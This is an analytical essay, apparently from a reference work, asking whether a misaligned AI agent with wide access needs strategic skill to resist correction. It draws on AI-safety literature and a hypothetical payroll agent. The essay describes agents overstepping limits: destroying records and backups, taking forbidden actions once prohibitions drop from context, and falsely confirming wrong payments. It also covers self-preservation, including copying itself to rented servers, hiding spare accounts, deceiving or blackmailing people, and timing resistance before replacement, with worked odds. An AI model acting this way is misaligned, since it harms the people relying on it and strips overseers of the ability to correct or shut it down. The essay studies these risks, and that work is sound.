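# Whether a misaligned AI with wide access needs high capability to resist correction

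## Access, capability and correction

AI researchers and regulators usually call it "loss of control" when people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. Much of the early writing on it was about machines far more intelligent than their makers. Companies now connect language models to email, bank accounts and cloud servers and let them act there with little supervision. Such models are called agents, and they raise the narrower question of whether an AI system that works against its owners' intentions needs high capability to resist correction, or whether wide access is enough.

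Suppose a firm of 400 people puts an AI agent that does mediocre work in charge of payroll, routine email and backups. Its owners wanted it to resolve discrepancies in the pay records, but training gave it a slightly different goal, to reduce the number of open discrepancies to zero. Deleting conflicting records achieves that goal just as well as correcting them. One weekend the agent deletes three years of records, along with the backups, which also contain discrepancies. It then pays all 400 people the wrong amount and emails them to confirm that the payment is correct.

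On Monday morning, very little would stop the owners from switching the agent off. An administrator could revoke its passwords in ten minutes. The agent might last longer if nobody noticed the problem because complaints went to the mailbox that the agent answers. It might also last longer if it had used the bank connection over the weekend to rent a server and copy itself there, which would have taken some foresight. Or the owners might know about the problem but leave the agent running because the payroll clerk left in the spring and wages are due on Friday.

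### Terms

An affordance is a resource or channel through which an AI system can affect the world. The affordances in the example are the mailbox, the bank connection and the backup server. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way, such as deleting files without asking. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrates the difference with a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but may not publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site. "Access" is shorthand for affordances and permissions together.

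A limit on what an agent may do can be enforced technically or only written in its instructions, and a written limit is fragile. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated office and IT work in which a forbidden action was sometimes technically possible. Agents on long jobs periodically replace their history with a summary, and the experiments varied whether that summary kept the prohibitions. When it dropped them and the forbidden action was available, agents took that action in as many as 55% of runs in the main experiment, 62% across ten further areas of work and 87% in a comparison confined to four areas. Restoring the prohibitions reduced the rate to zero, even though the action was still possible. The agents needed no cunning to take the forbidden action, because the prohibition was no longer in the text they were working from.

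*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using those affordances to get more. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find a calculator. By these definitions, connecting the payroll agent to the bank greatly expands its contextual capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Much of the dispute is about reachable capabilities, specifically whether a mediocre system could use a mailbox and some money to get into a position from which nobody can remove it.

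(Usage is not settled. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, "capabilities" are the actions a system can carry out with its tools, and "affordances" are its components and design, so the same word can mean nearly opposite things in two papers.)

Productive capability is skill at the work people deploy a system to do, and it makes them want to keep the system. Strategic competence is skill at pursuing long-term goals when people may respond, and it includes planning, modelling opponents, concealment and recovering from setbacks. A system could be excellent at bookkeeping but very bad at predicting what an administrator will do after finding an empty backup folder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, lists capabilities relevant to loss of control. Most are strategic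 in this sense, including deception, inferring what people believe and want, evading oversight and persuasion.

A system is misaligned when it pursues or produces outcomes that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A slightly wrong target, like the payroll agent's, is enough, even without malice. Correction means stopping, retraining, restricting or withdrawing the system once people want to. A system that nobody has tried to correct has not resisted correction, however long it has been running. Lasting resistance means that a system stays in operation, still faulty, despite sustained efforts to correct it.

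### Irreversible harm is not resistance

The payroll agent has permanently destroyed the records and their copies, but it has not resisted correction. Even a weak program can easily do this kind of harm. A ten-line script with a mistyped folder name can empty a server, though its operator can still correct the script.

A system can also show lasting resistance while causing only recoverable harm, meaning harm that people can undo at a bearable cost once they notice it. Suppose the agent underpays each employee by a few dollars a month, the firm refunds the difference every quarter, and every attempt to replace the agent over six years fails. The resistance is lasting whether it comes from something the agent does or from how the firm works.

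Published definitions of loss of control often conflate being unable to reverse what an AI system has done with being unable to correct the system itself. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses both meanings. Its summary describes an operator who can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unintended outcomes, but a few pages later it describes an operator who cannot revert the system to an earlier safe state. Under the first definition, the payroll agent counts as a loss of control as soon as the backups disappear. Under the second it does not, because the firm can switch the agent off or reinstall last month's version at any time.

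*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates three tasks that responders would have to carry out. Containment ends a system's ability to operate freely. Neutralisation then removes the threat, so that it does not return when the emergency measures end. Recovery repairs the damage. For the payroll agent, containment takes ten minutes, neutralisation is trivial, and recovery may never be complete.

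The firm did lose control that weekend, in one reasonable sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The firm wanted to pay its staff correctly and can no longer do so. On the paper's account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause this through disruption alone. That seems right, and worth worrying about, but it leaves open whether the owners can get rid of the system that caused the disruption.

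### Severity and persistence

*The Loss of Control Playbook* is the most developed attempt to put such cases on a scale. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and placed the 12 most concrete on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event, which includes both keeping the system from doing further harm and halting the harmful process it has already started. In a footnote, they compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence therefore does not measure whether anyone can repair the damage.

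From the axes they derive three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios fall in the bounded range and the other four in the strict one. They conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control. Their examples of deviation include a coding agent that wiped a company's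 database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

The payroll agent belongs with these. The Playbook's scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 at zero to $550 trillion at 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

If the ruined weekend costs the firm $2 million, it scores about 43. The $1.4 billion line is at 62, so a gap of about 19 points represents a 700-fold difference in cost.

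If the same agent worked at a payroll bureau that pays ten million people $200 a day each, permanently losing one day's wages would mean a $2 billion loss, large enough to count as a bounded loss of control. Wider access would make the accident more severe without any change in the agent's strategic competence. An administrator could still revoke its passwords in ten minutes, so the accident would remain a deviation when judged by how hard it is to contain.

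The Playbook's graph cannot show a case like that, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which puts every point on the diagonal. They did so because long-running scenarios in the literature rarely come with enough detail to estimate their persistence separately. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but judge that the two roughly match in the scenarios they plotted. The graph therefore leaves out disasters that end as soon as someone shuts the system down and minor problems that prove impossible to remove, which are the cases that would distinguish the effects of access from those of strategic skill.

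Something similar happens at the top of the scale. A crude program with direct control of nuclear weapons could in principle cause a strict loss of control by malfunctioning once, without outwitting anyone. Stix and colleagues would refuse such a deployment whatever the benefits. Extinction is permanent because no one is left to correct anything, so at that extreme the difference between irreversible harm and an uncorrectable system stops mattering in practice, though it matters a good deal everywhere below that.

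### Disagreement over the definition

An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, said the term "loss of control" was "poorly defined to date". Its definitions differ on exactly the points in dispute.

Definitions of loss of control differ partly in how capable the system must be. Some writers surveyed by Stix and colleagues reserve the term for machines more intelligent than people, or for superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires a "sufficiently capable machine" but doesn't specify the level. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required abilities well beyond those of systems at the time, and its 2026 successor says experts do not agree on what combination or level of abilities would be needed. Ying and colleagues set the lowest threshold, counting any unauthorised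 action that has an external effect and that nothing blocks, which could include an email assistant acting without permission because it forgot an instruction.

The definitions also differ on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without specifying for how long. The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" appears in both the 2025 safety report and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The 2026 safety report focuses on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Read literally, the European definition covers the payroll agent for one weekend, though Stix and colleagues argue that its drafters cannot have meant anything so small. The other definitions exclude that case.

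Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether the AI must actively cause it. The Singapore document covers both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it. The 2026 safety report's chapter on loss of control leaves out the passive kind. This excludes a firm that keeps a bad payroll agent because it has nobody else to do the wages, though such dependence may be the most common way for a bad system to survive. Lasting resistance to correction is a more useful test than any of these definitions because it requires neither a particular level of intelligence nor a culprit.

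### Why the answer matters

One plan for making very capable AI safe is to use AI that is roughly as capable as people to look for faults in stronger systems, check their work and do much of the research on aligning them. These helpers may be somewhat misaligned themselves. That is tolerable if people can always correct weak models, because a bad helper would only waste time and spoil some results before someone noticed and replaced it. But the work requires wide access to code, computing power and the training of new models, and Stix and colleagues class AI research among the settings where a malfunction would do the most damage. If access alone can make a system uncorrectable, the plan puts possibly misaligned systems where they would be hardest to remove.

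The answer also determines whether precautions should focus on restricting access, measuring strategic skill, or making sure that organisations can operate without the systems they rely on. Each of these approaches matches one of the main positions.

The access view is that a misaligned system of ordinary ability becomes uncorrectable once people have given it enough affordances and permissions in important places. The strategic view is that access is of little use to a system without the skill to exploit it against opponents, so weak models do only local harm, which people can notice and undo. The institutional view is that the main obstacle to correction is inertia, the delay or refusal that comes from the interests, habits, dependence and rules of people and organisations. This view implies that an equally useful program with no goals or plans of its own would often have taken just as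 long to remove.

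## The case that access matters more than intelligence

Suppose the payroll agent's maker sells it to 5,000 firms the size of the first. The agent is no better at planning, but it now handles the wages of two million people, and it has bank credentials and the same mistaken goal at every firm. On the access view, a change like this does more to make a system uncorrectable than better reasoning would. A person of ordinary ability can be very hard to remove from the right position, and companies can put an AI system in more positions at once than any person could hold.

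### How access can stand in for skill

An AI agent that runs a firm's payroll already has the login it needs to move money, while an outsider would have to steal a password or talk somebody into making the transfer. Stix and colleagues give a more worrying example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and so can assign itself more computing resources or widen its own privileges. If it is also allowed to run arbitrary code, it can do this without its overseer knowing.

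An administrator can revoke a password in ten minutes, but only if they know it exists. An agent might create spare accounts in advance out of cunning, or it might leave hundreds of working accounts behind because creating accounts is part of its job and nobody kept a list. Some of its processes could then keep running after its owners believed they had stopped it. This is about as close as access alone comes to producing resistance.

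Having more copies makes this clean-up larger, depending on where they run. The maker can stop all 5,000 together if they run on its servers, but if each firm runs its own, 5,000 administrators have to notice the problem and act. A commentary published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, treats scale as a risk in its own right, because AI can do more things, and do them faster, than people ever have.

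Copies of an agent also share its faults. Suppose 5,000 firms each have a human payroll clerk with a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, independently of the others. On an average day, about 50 firms have a serious mistake, and the other 4,950 could lend them a clerk. Now suppose the firms use identical AI agents instead, with a 1% chance each day of meeting an input that makes them all fail. Nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day every firm fails at once. The average number of failures is the same, but no firm has a working agent to lend, and replacing one copy with another doesn't fix anything. Stix and colleagues cite a real input of this kind, a rare string of letters that users discovered in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. When asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute".

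The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) argues that the likelihood and severity of losing control depend heavily on the deployment environment. It describes that environment by its criticality, meaning the importance of the systems the AI deals with, such as energy grids or financial systems, and by the AI's access and permissions. ("Access" there means roughly what "affordances" means here.) An AI system that can reach cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

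Stix and colleagues add that the most dangerous settings are complex and leave little time to respond, so a malfunction can spread through connected systems before anyone intervenes. A crude program could black out a region without planning for the engineers' response, because the grid would fail before they could act. But the engineers could remove the program after restoring power. A critical setting therefore makes an accident worse, but it makes an AI hard to correct only where removing the AI is dangerous, for instance if nobody can run the grid without it.

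That kind of dependence can develop while a system is working well. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A hospital could still switch its software off after a 6% decline, but a firm that has let its last payroll clerk go would find that harder. Some researchers fear that whole societies could slowly become this dependent, which they call gradual disempowerment. An AI does not need strategic competence for people to become dependent on it, but it does need to be useful.

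In the scenarios Bengio and colleagues consider, an AI system needs more than access. It must also have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. A bad environment makes those capabilities and that propensity more dangerous, but both are still necessary.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried, leaving aside why they would. He made the well-known argument that AI systems could still be dangerous if they could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, provided there were enough copies. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that could out-plan everyone and invent new weapons.

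His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Once training is over, its owner can use the same amount of computing power to run copies:

copy-years = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million

That is roughly 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky says this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, and he thinks their number could quickly reach the billions.

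The inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI progress by comparison with biology. Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. He also assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training uses about ten times as much as she estimates, in her central case, will be available by that year. Raising only the computing power per copy to her central estimate would cut the result to about 32 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher number, though for a later date.

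The number of copies also depends on how much computation went into training. If a model needed just as much computation to run but only a ten-thousandth as much to train, its owner would have enough computation to run about 32,000 copies, unless the owner rented more. So a mediocre model won't automatically have hundreds of millions of copies.

Karnofsky agrees that people could still unplug the servers, which would make things harder for the AIs. He expects the AIs to mostly behave while their numbers grow, and to look for a "headquarters" that is safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent servers, which the authorities would struggle to identify because they would officially be human property. They might also exploit security holes in a company's own servers and fake the signs that they were still working for it. If AI systems were already operating drones and other military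 equipment, they might defend some territory.

He thinks keeping human-level AI rare would not remove the danger, because it would leave spare computing power for a system to exploit. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere". A single system that broke into enough servers could copy itself, make money and rent more servers.

Nearly every step of this scenario takes strategic skill. The AIs have to wait for the right moment, deceive or blackmail people, and keep misleading the company that owns the servers. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the systems have human-like research and planning abilities and that they coordinate, and he suggests that each might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader. He makes a good case that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence, but not that it could do so without skill. Three hundred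 million payroll agents would delete a great many records, but his argument doesn't show that they could stop administrators from revoking their passwords. Whether a large group of weak agents can do things that no single one can is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test.

Similar warnings have since come with much shorter timescales. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI against other people. Taking over the internet would mean getting into many machines whose owners had never given the AI access, so Amodei's warning is at least as much about skill as about access.

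### Access that keeps widening

Stix and colleagues argue that people will give a possibly misaligned system wide access gradually and for ordinary reasons. As AI systems improve, it becomes more profitable to use them in complex and sensitive work, and they can do more of that work if they have broad affordances and permissions. A company that is careful at first may later misjudge the system, accept more risk in return for more useful work, or feel that it has to keep up with its competitors. Stix and colleagues expect that restricting access will eventually become either undesirable or too difficult.

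Stix and colleagues call the resulting condition a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire on its own, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, an ordinary software failure unrelated to the system's goals. They conclude that every deployment in this state is "a roll of the dice". Solving the alignment problem would not make the situation safe, because the system would also have to work without a serious fault for its entire service life, and nobody could prove in advance that it would.

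The argument has the form of a repeated gamble. If the chance of a trigger is p each year, and the years are independent, then

chance of at least one trigger in n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the annual risk p is 1%, the cumulative risk is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. The total approaches certainty if p stays constant, but not if p falls fast enough. If people halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues allow for something like this when they recommend holding the danger in permanent suspension through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. They think this would be difficult because the risk changes whenever a system's capabilities or access change.

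The argument supports the pure access view less than it first appears to, because the definition of the state of vulnerability includes "sufficient capabilities". A payroll agent with access to every system but no relevant abilities would not meet it. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to concentrate on access because an organisation can restrict an agent's permissions today, without waiting for experts to settle which capabilities matter. That seems a sensible practical reason to start with access, even if capability does more to make a system uncorrectable.

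Malfunction alone explains harm better than it explains resistance to correction. A bug would not keep a program running after its operators decided to remove it, unless it happened to disable the controls they needed.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that access matters more than intelligence, and they find this reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, though their biology has hardly changed. A very capable AI could likewise have little power if people gave it few ways to act.

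Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop more capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power and escaping control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a highly capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose limiting its power, using methods that come largely from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, each system gets only the access its task requires. A rule that no payroll program may delete backups, for example, would have saved the firm's records without changing the agent's goal. Circuit breakers halt operations that cross a safety threshold, and designers make actions reversible where they can.

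Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to have to earn their access. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. They allow for exceptions, such as a misbehaving agent that controls almost every consumer device and could cause catastrophic data loss, though they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a significant gap because the military is one of the settings that worry Stix and colleagues most.

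*AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the idea that companies test that AI is reliable before deploying it widely. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. This is good evidence that a system can reach a huge audience before it has been shown to be reliable, but not much evidence that access makes a system uncorrectable, since the company was able to stop Grok when it wanted to.

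In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't expect cleverer systems to escape these limits, because many of the limits lie in organisations, laws and infrastructure, and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they call institutions an important source of stability. But they say these institutions need serious reform, and that the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to shocks.

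Both camps think that people largely decide how much access AI systems get, but they disagree about what people will choose under commercial pressure. Stix and colleagues expect competition to keep widening access, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth deploying. Either could be right about a particular industry, and the payroll agent's 5,000 customers might include firms from both kinds of industry.

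Even if AI systems are given ever wider access, that does not explain why a system would keep its access after people had decided to revoke it. The system might hide a copy of itself or mislead the administrator, and then its skill would matter a great deal. Its skill would matter much less if the administrator could revoke its access but chose not to because the system runs payroll and wages are due on Friday.

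## The reply that lasting resistance needs strategic skill

On the strategic view, a misaligned system is hard to remove only if it can work against the people removing it, and that takes skill. Suppose an administrator starts to remove a payroll agent by revoking its passwords, closing its cloud accounts and asking the bank to block its payments. If the agent did not anticipate this, it will have made no preparations and will probably be gone within hours, however wide its access was. The strategic view holds that most weak systems would end this way.

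The argument has four premises:

1. A misaligned system with little strategic competence does only local harm.
2. People notice local harm, undo it and correct the system.
3. To outlast sustained attempts at correction, a system has to foresee what its correctors will do, hide from them, secure resources, win allies and adapt when something goes wrong.
4. Only a highly capable system can do all five of these things together.

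If all four are true, a weak system cannot show lasting resistance, whatever access people give it. Its access still affects how much damage it does before people stop it.

### What the premises rest on

The claim that weak systems do only local harm relies on the idea that a system that doesn't seek power is confined to the power it already has. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on how AI could permanently disempower humanity. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not try to evade the people cleaning it up.

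Simple misaligned systems do often fail in ways that are easy to notice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Anyone who looked at the agent or the tomatoes would have known that something was wrong.

But an AI with wide access can do more than local harm, even without any strategic competence. For example, a payroll agent that works for 5,000 firms can ruin two million people's wages. The argument can still hold if its first premise is only that the harm stops growing once people respond.

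The second premise holds only if somebody looks, traces the harm to the system and wants to act. Payroll errors are among the easiest harms to trace, because 400 people read their payslips, but a slight bias in a bank's lending decisions might go unnoticed for years. People can also notice a problem without solving it, as Carlsmith points out with the example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at high levels by the late 1960s, and emissions are still a problem today. He adds that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to attribute, but climate change shows that a problem with no strategic competence can persist for decades after people notice it.

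Things that copy themselves pose a similar problem for the third premise. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison to power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, though they lack such an AI's agency and intelligence. Influenza has persisted through decades of vaccination without any foresight, so foresight cannot be necessary for every kind of persistence. The premise is more plausible for a system that runs in one place, where people could find it and switch it off unless it did something clever to stop them.

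The fourth premise holds only if a weakness in one of the five skills undoes the others and weak systems have such a weakness. There is some reason to expect that they will. Developers fix the faults that customers complain about, so a payroll agent's arithmetic should improve, but nobody at a payroll company trains it to outwit administrators. It could therefore become excellent at tax codes while remaining hopeless at concealment. However, many agents run on general-purpose models, which developers also train in planning, persuasion and computer security because other customers pay for those skills. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for a narrow payroll program than for a general-purpose model doing payroll.

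### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's report carefully describes what a dangerous system would need. It focuses on systems with three properties, which he calls advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

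AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense, but it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as planning only if it produces the text to advance its own objectives. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

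The payroll agent may well plan, since closing every discrepancy takes several steps. It doesn't outperform the best humans at anything that brings power, and if its model of the world contains only pay records, it lacks strategic awareness. It could have access to every account in the firm and still fail to anticipate the administrator's intervention.

Carlsmith was asking what it would take to disempower nearly all of humanity, a much bigger task than staying on one firm's servers. Disempowering humanity might require a system to hack better than any human, while staying on the servers might only require it to fool one overworked administrator. So planning and strategic awareness seem more relevant to lasting resistance than advanced capability does. Even in his own analysis, Carlsmith doesn't require human-level ability at every task. He deliberately includes systems that might not be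 very threatening, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### What a system would have to overcome

In his chapter on correction, Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. His definition is narrower than the one used here, which also covers the payroll agent, even though it isn't seeking power. Some corrections would be easy. For example, a laboratory might notice that a system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down. A system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to eradicate.

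He lists the ways a system might gain power and finds practical limits on most of them. To hack successfully, the system would have to beat the defences of its time, which may also use AI. Making computer chips takes factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. How much money the system could make depends on its starting position and competition as well as its talent. It might recruit human helpers through payment, promises, persuasion or blackmail, but all of these involve revealing something to someone. A system might be good at several of these and still fail, because success also depends on how strong the opposition is.

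The people opposing a misaligned AI may also learn from a serious incident. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban some kinds of system. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, probably larger than was wise. A misaligned system that failed conspicuously could make it harder for later ones to resist correction.

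Carlsmith thinks correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he gives several ways it could fail. AI capabilities could grow too quickly for people to learn from earlier failures. Developers who accept more risk could outcompete careful ones, including those trying to use safer AI for defence. And some fixes could change a system's behaviour without changing its objectives. For instance, penalising a model for the lies people catch might teach it to tell only lies they won't catch.

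Carlsmith also briefly considers a case in which people cannot remove a system, or decide that removing it would do too much damage, and end up sharing power with it. For example, they might have to shut down the internet to destroy every copy. This would be lasting resistance without a takeover, and it might require much less skill than his main scenario.

### How much intelligence buys

Intelligence alone may not give a system much power, although the reply treats high capability as the requirement that is hard to meet. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace (2022) attributes people's power mostly to the tools and knowledge they inherit in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares a Stone Age genius, who may spend a whole day fetching water, with an ordinary American today, who can have drinks delivered from other continents.

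Grace makes the same point about invention. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Mensa, an organization for people with high IQ scores, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also reports a rough estimate that, within a single society, people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

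The evidence about IQ is fairly weak here, because earnings are a poor measure of how well someone could avoid being removed from a job, and AI systems may differ from each other and from people much more than people differ from one another. Grace also expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. But her historical argument supports the reply, because it makes it hard to believe that a somewhat clever system could quickly overpower everyone.

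Some facts also can't be worked out by thinking alone. Even a brilliant system can't reliably guess a stranger's password from a chat log on the first try, because the log doesn't contain enough information. It would have to experiment, and each failed login leaves evidence that an administrator could find. The administrator can use AI too. As Grace points out, the right comparison is between an AI agent and people equipped with the latest AI tools, so the level of skill that counts as high rises as those tools improve.

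However, Grace's list of other sources of power includes money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. People can give some of these to an AI system that isn't especially clever. For example, a mediocre payroll agent already has a bank connection, and the accounts staff may like it. In Grace's view, how much power AI systems have depends heavily on the affordances people grant them, which is close to the access view.

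### Attempts that come too early

If strategic skill improves gradually from one system to the next, people should see clumsy attempts at resistance before they see competent ones. A weak misaligned system tries to copy itself or move money and gets caught, which alerts people to the problem. Carlsmith calls such events warning shots, and he thinks they are plausible because weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. People then improve their defences and do more research on alignment. If the defences improve faster than the systems do, no system becomes skilled enough to overcome them.

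A weak system might act too early because it misjudges its chances. It might also act early for a good reason, if its developers are likely to retrain or replace it before its chances improve. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance in a year. If there is an 80% chance that the developers will have replaced the system by then, waiting gives it only a 0.2 × 40% = 8% chance of success, so it does better to act now. If the chance of replacement is 50%, waiting gives it a 20% chance. Waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of replacement is below 75%.

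That calculation assumes the system cares only about a successful attempt. In a later essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith argues that earlier discussions, including some of his own, said too little about what else would affect the choice. He gives the example of an employee wondering whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She would consider how much she could get, her chance of success, what would happen if she failed, how she felt about what she would have to do along the way, and how good her life would be if she kept her job.

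Leaving aside her scruples about the method, a simple version of this is that she goes ahead only if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the chance of success, S and F are how much she values success and failure, and N is how much she values keeping her job. If S is 100, F is 0 and N is 30, she needs a better than 30% chance. If failure means prison, and F is −50, she needs a better than 53% chance. A system that expects its developers to erase its goals next week has a low N, so it might try at much worse odds. A system that is fairly content with its work might never try at all.

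Thorstad's objection is about whether a system would be willing to act on an opportunity. He says that even if power would help an agent achieve many of its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power at the expense of everything else it values. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that those who fear catastrophe need to show that AI agents would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Resisting removal from one firm would require a much less extreme motive. Still, an agent that places some value on following instructions might let the administrator remove it even if it had the skill to prevent this.

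The usual answer to the early-attempt argument is that a misaligned system may wait. Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, because the systems will get better at predicting which attempts people would detect. A system may need much the same understanding to recognize the benefits of power as to recognize the consequences of getting caught. In that case, the period of obvious failures could be short or never happen. Fewer incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their systems had become more careful.

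This answer weakens the idea that people will get plenty of warning. But it doesn't support the claim that weak systems can resist correction, because deliberately waiting for the right moment takes strategic skill. A system without that skill gets caught early, which is consistent with the reply.

A system can also seem to wait without any strategic skill. The payroll agent might reconcile accounts perfectly for two years because every discrepancy it met had an obvious correction. Then the firm buys a competitor whose records are a mess, and the agent starts deleting them. Nobody had warning of this, though the agent never concealed anything. Carlsmith allows for this too, since a system that behaved well in all its developers' tests may meet something new after deployment. By then the firm may have given it much more access and come to depend on it. But once the deletions begin, the agent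 lacks the strategic skill to resist, so the administrator can remove it as easily as before.

### Five steps that all have to work

The third and fourth premises depend on the difficulty of doing several things in succession. Suppose that a system has to foresee the correctors' next move, hide, secure resources, win an ally and adapt after a setback, and that failing at any one of these ends the attempt. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, then

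0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

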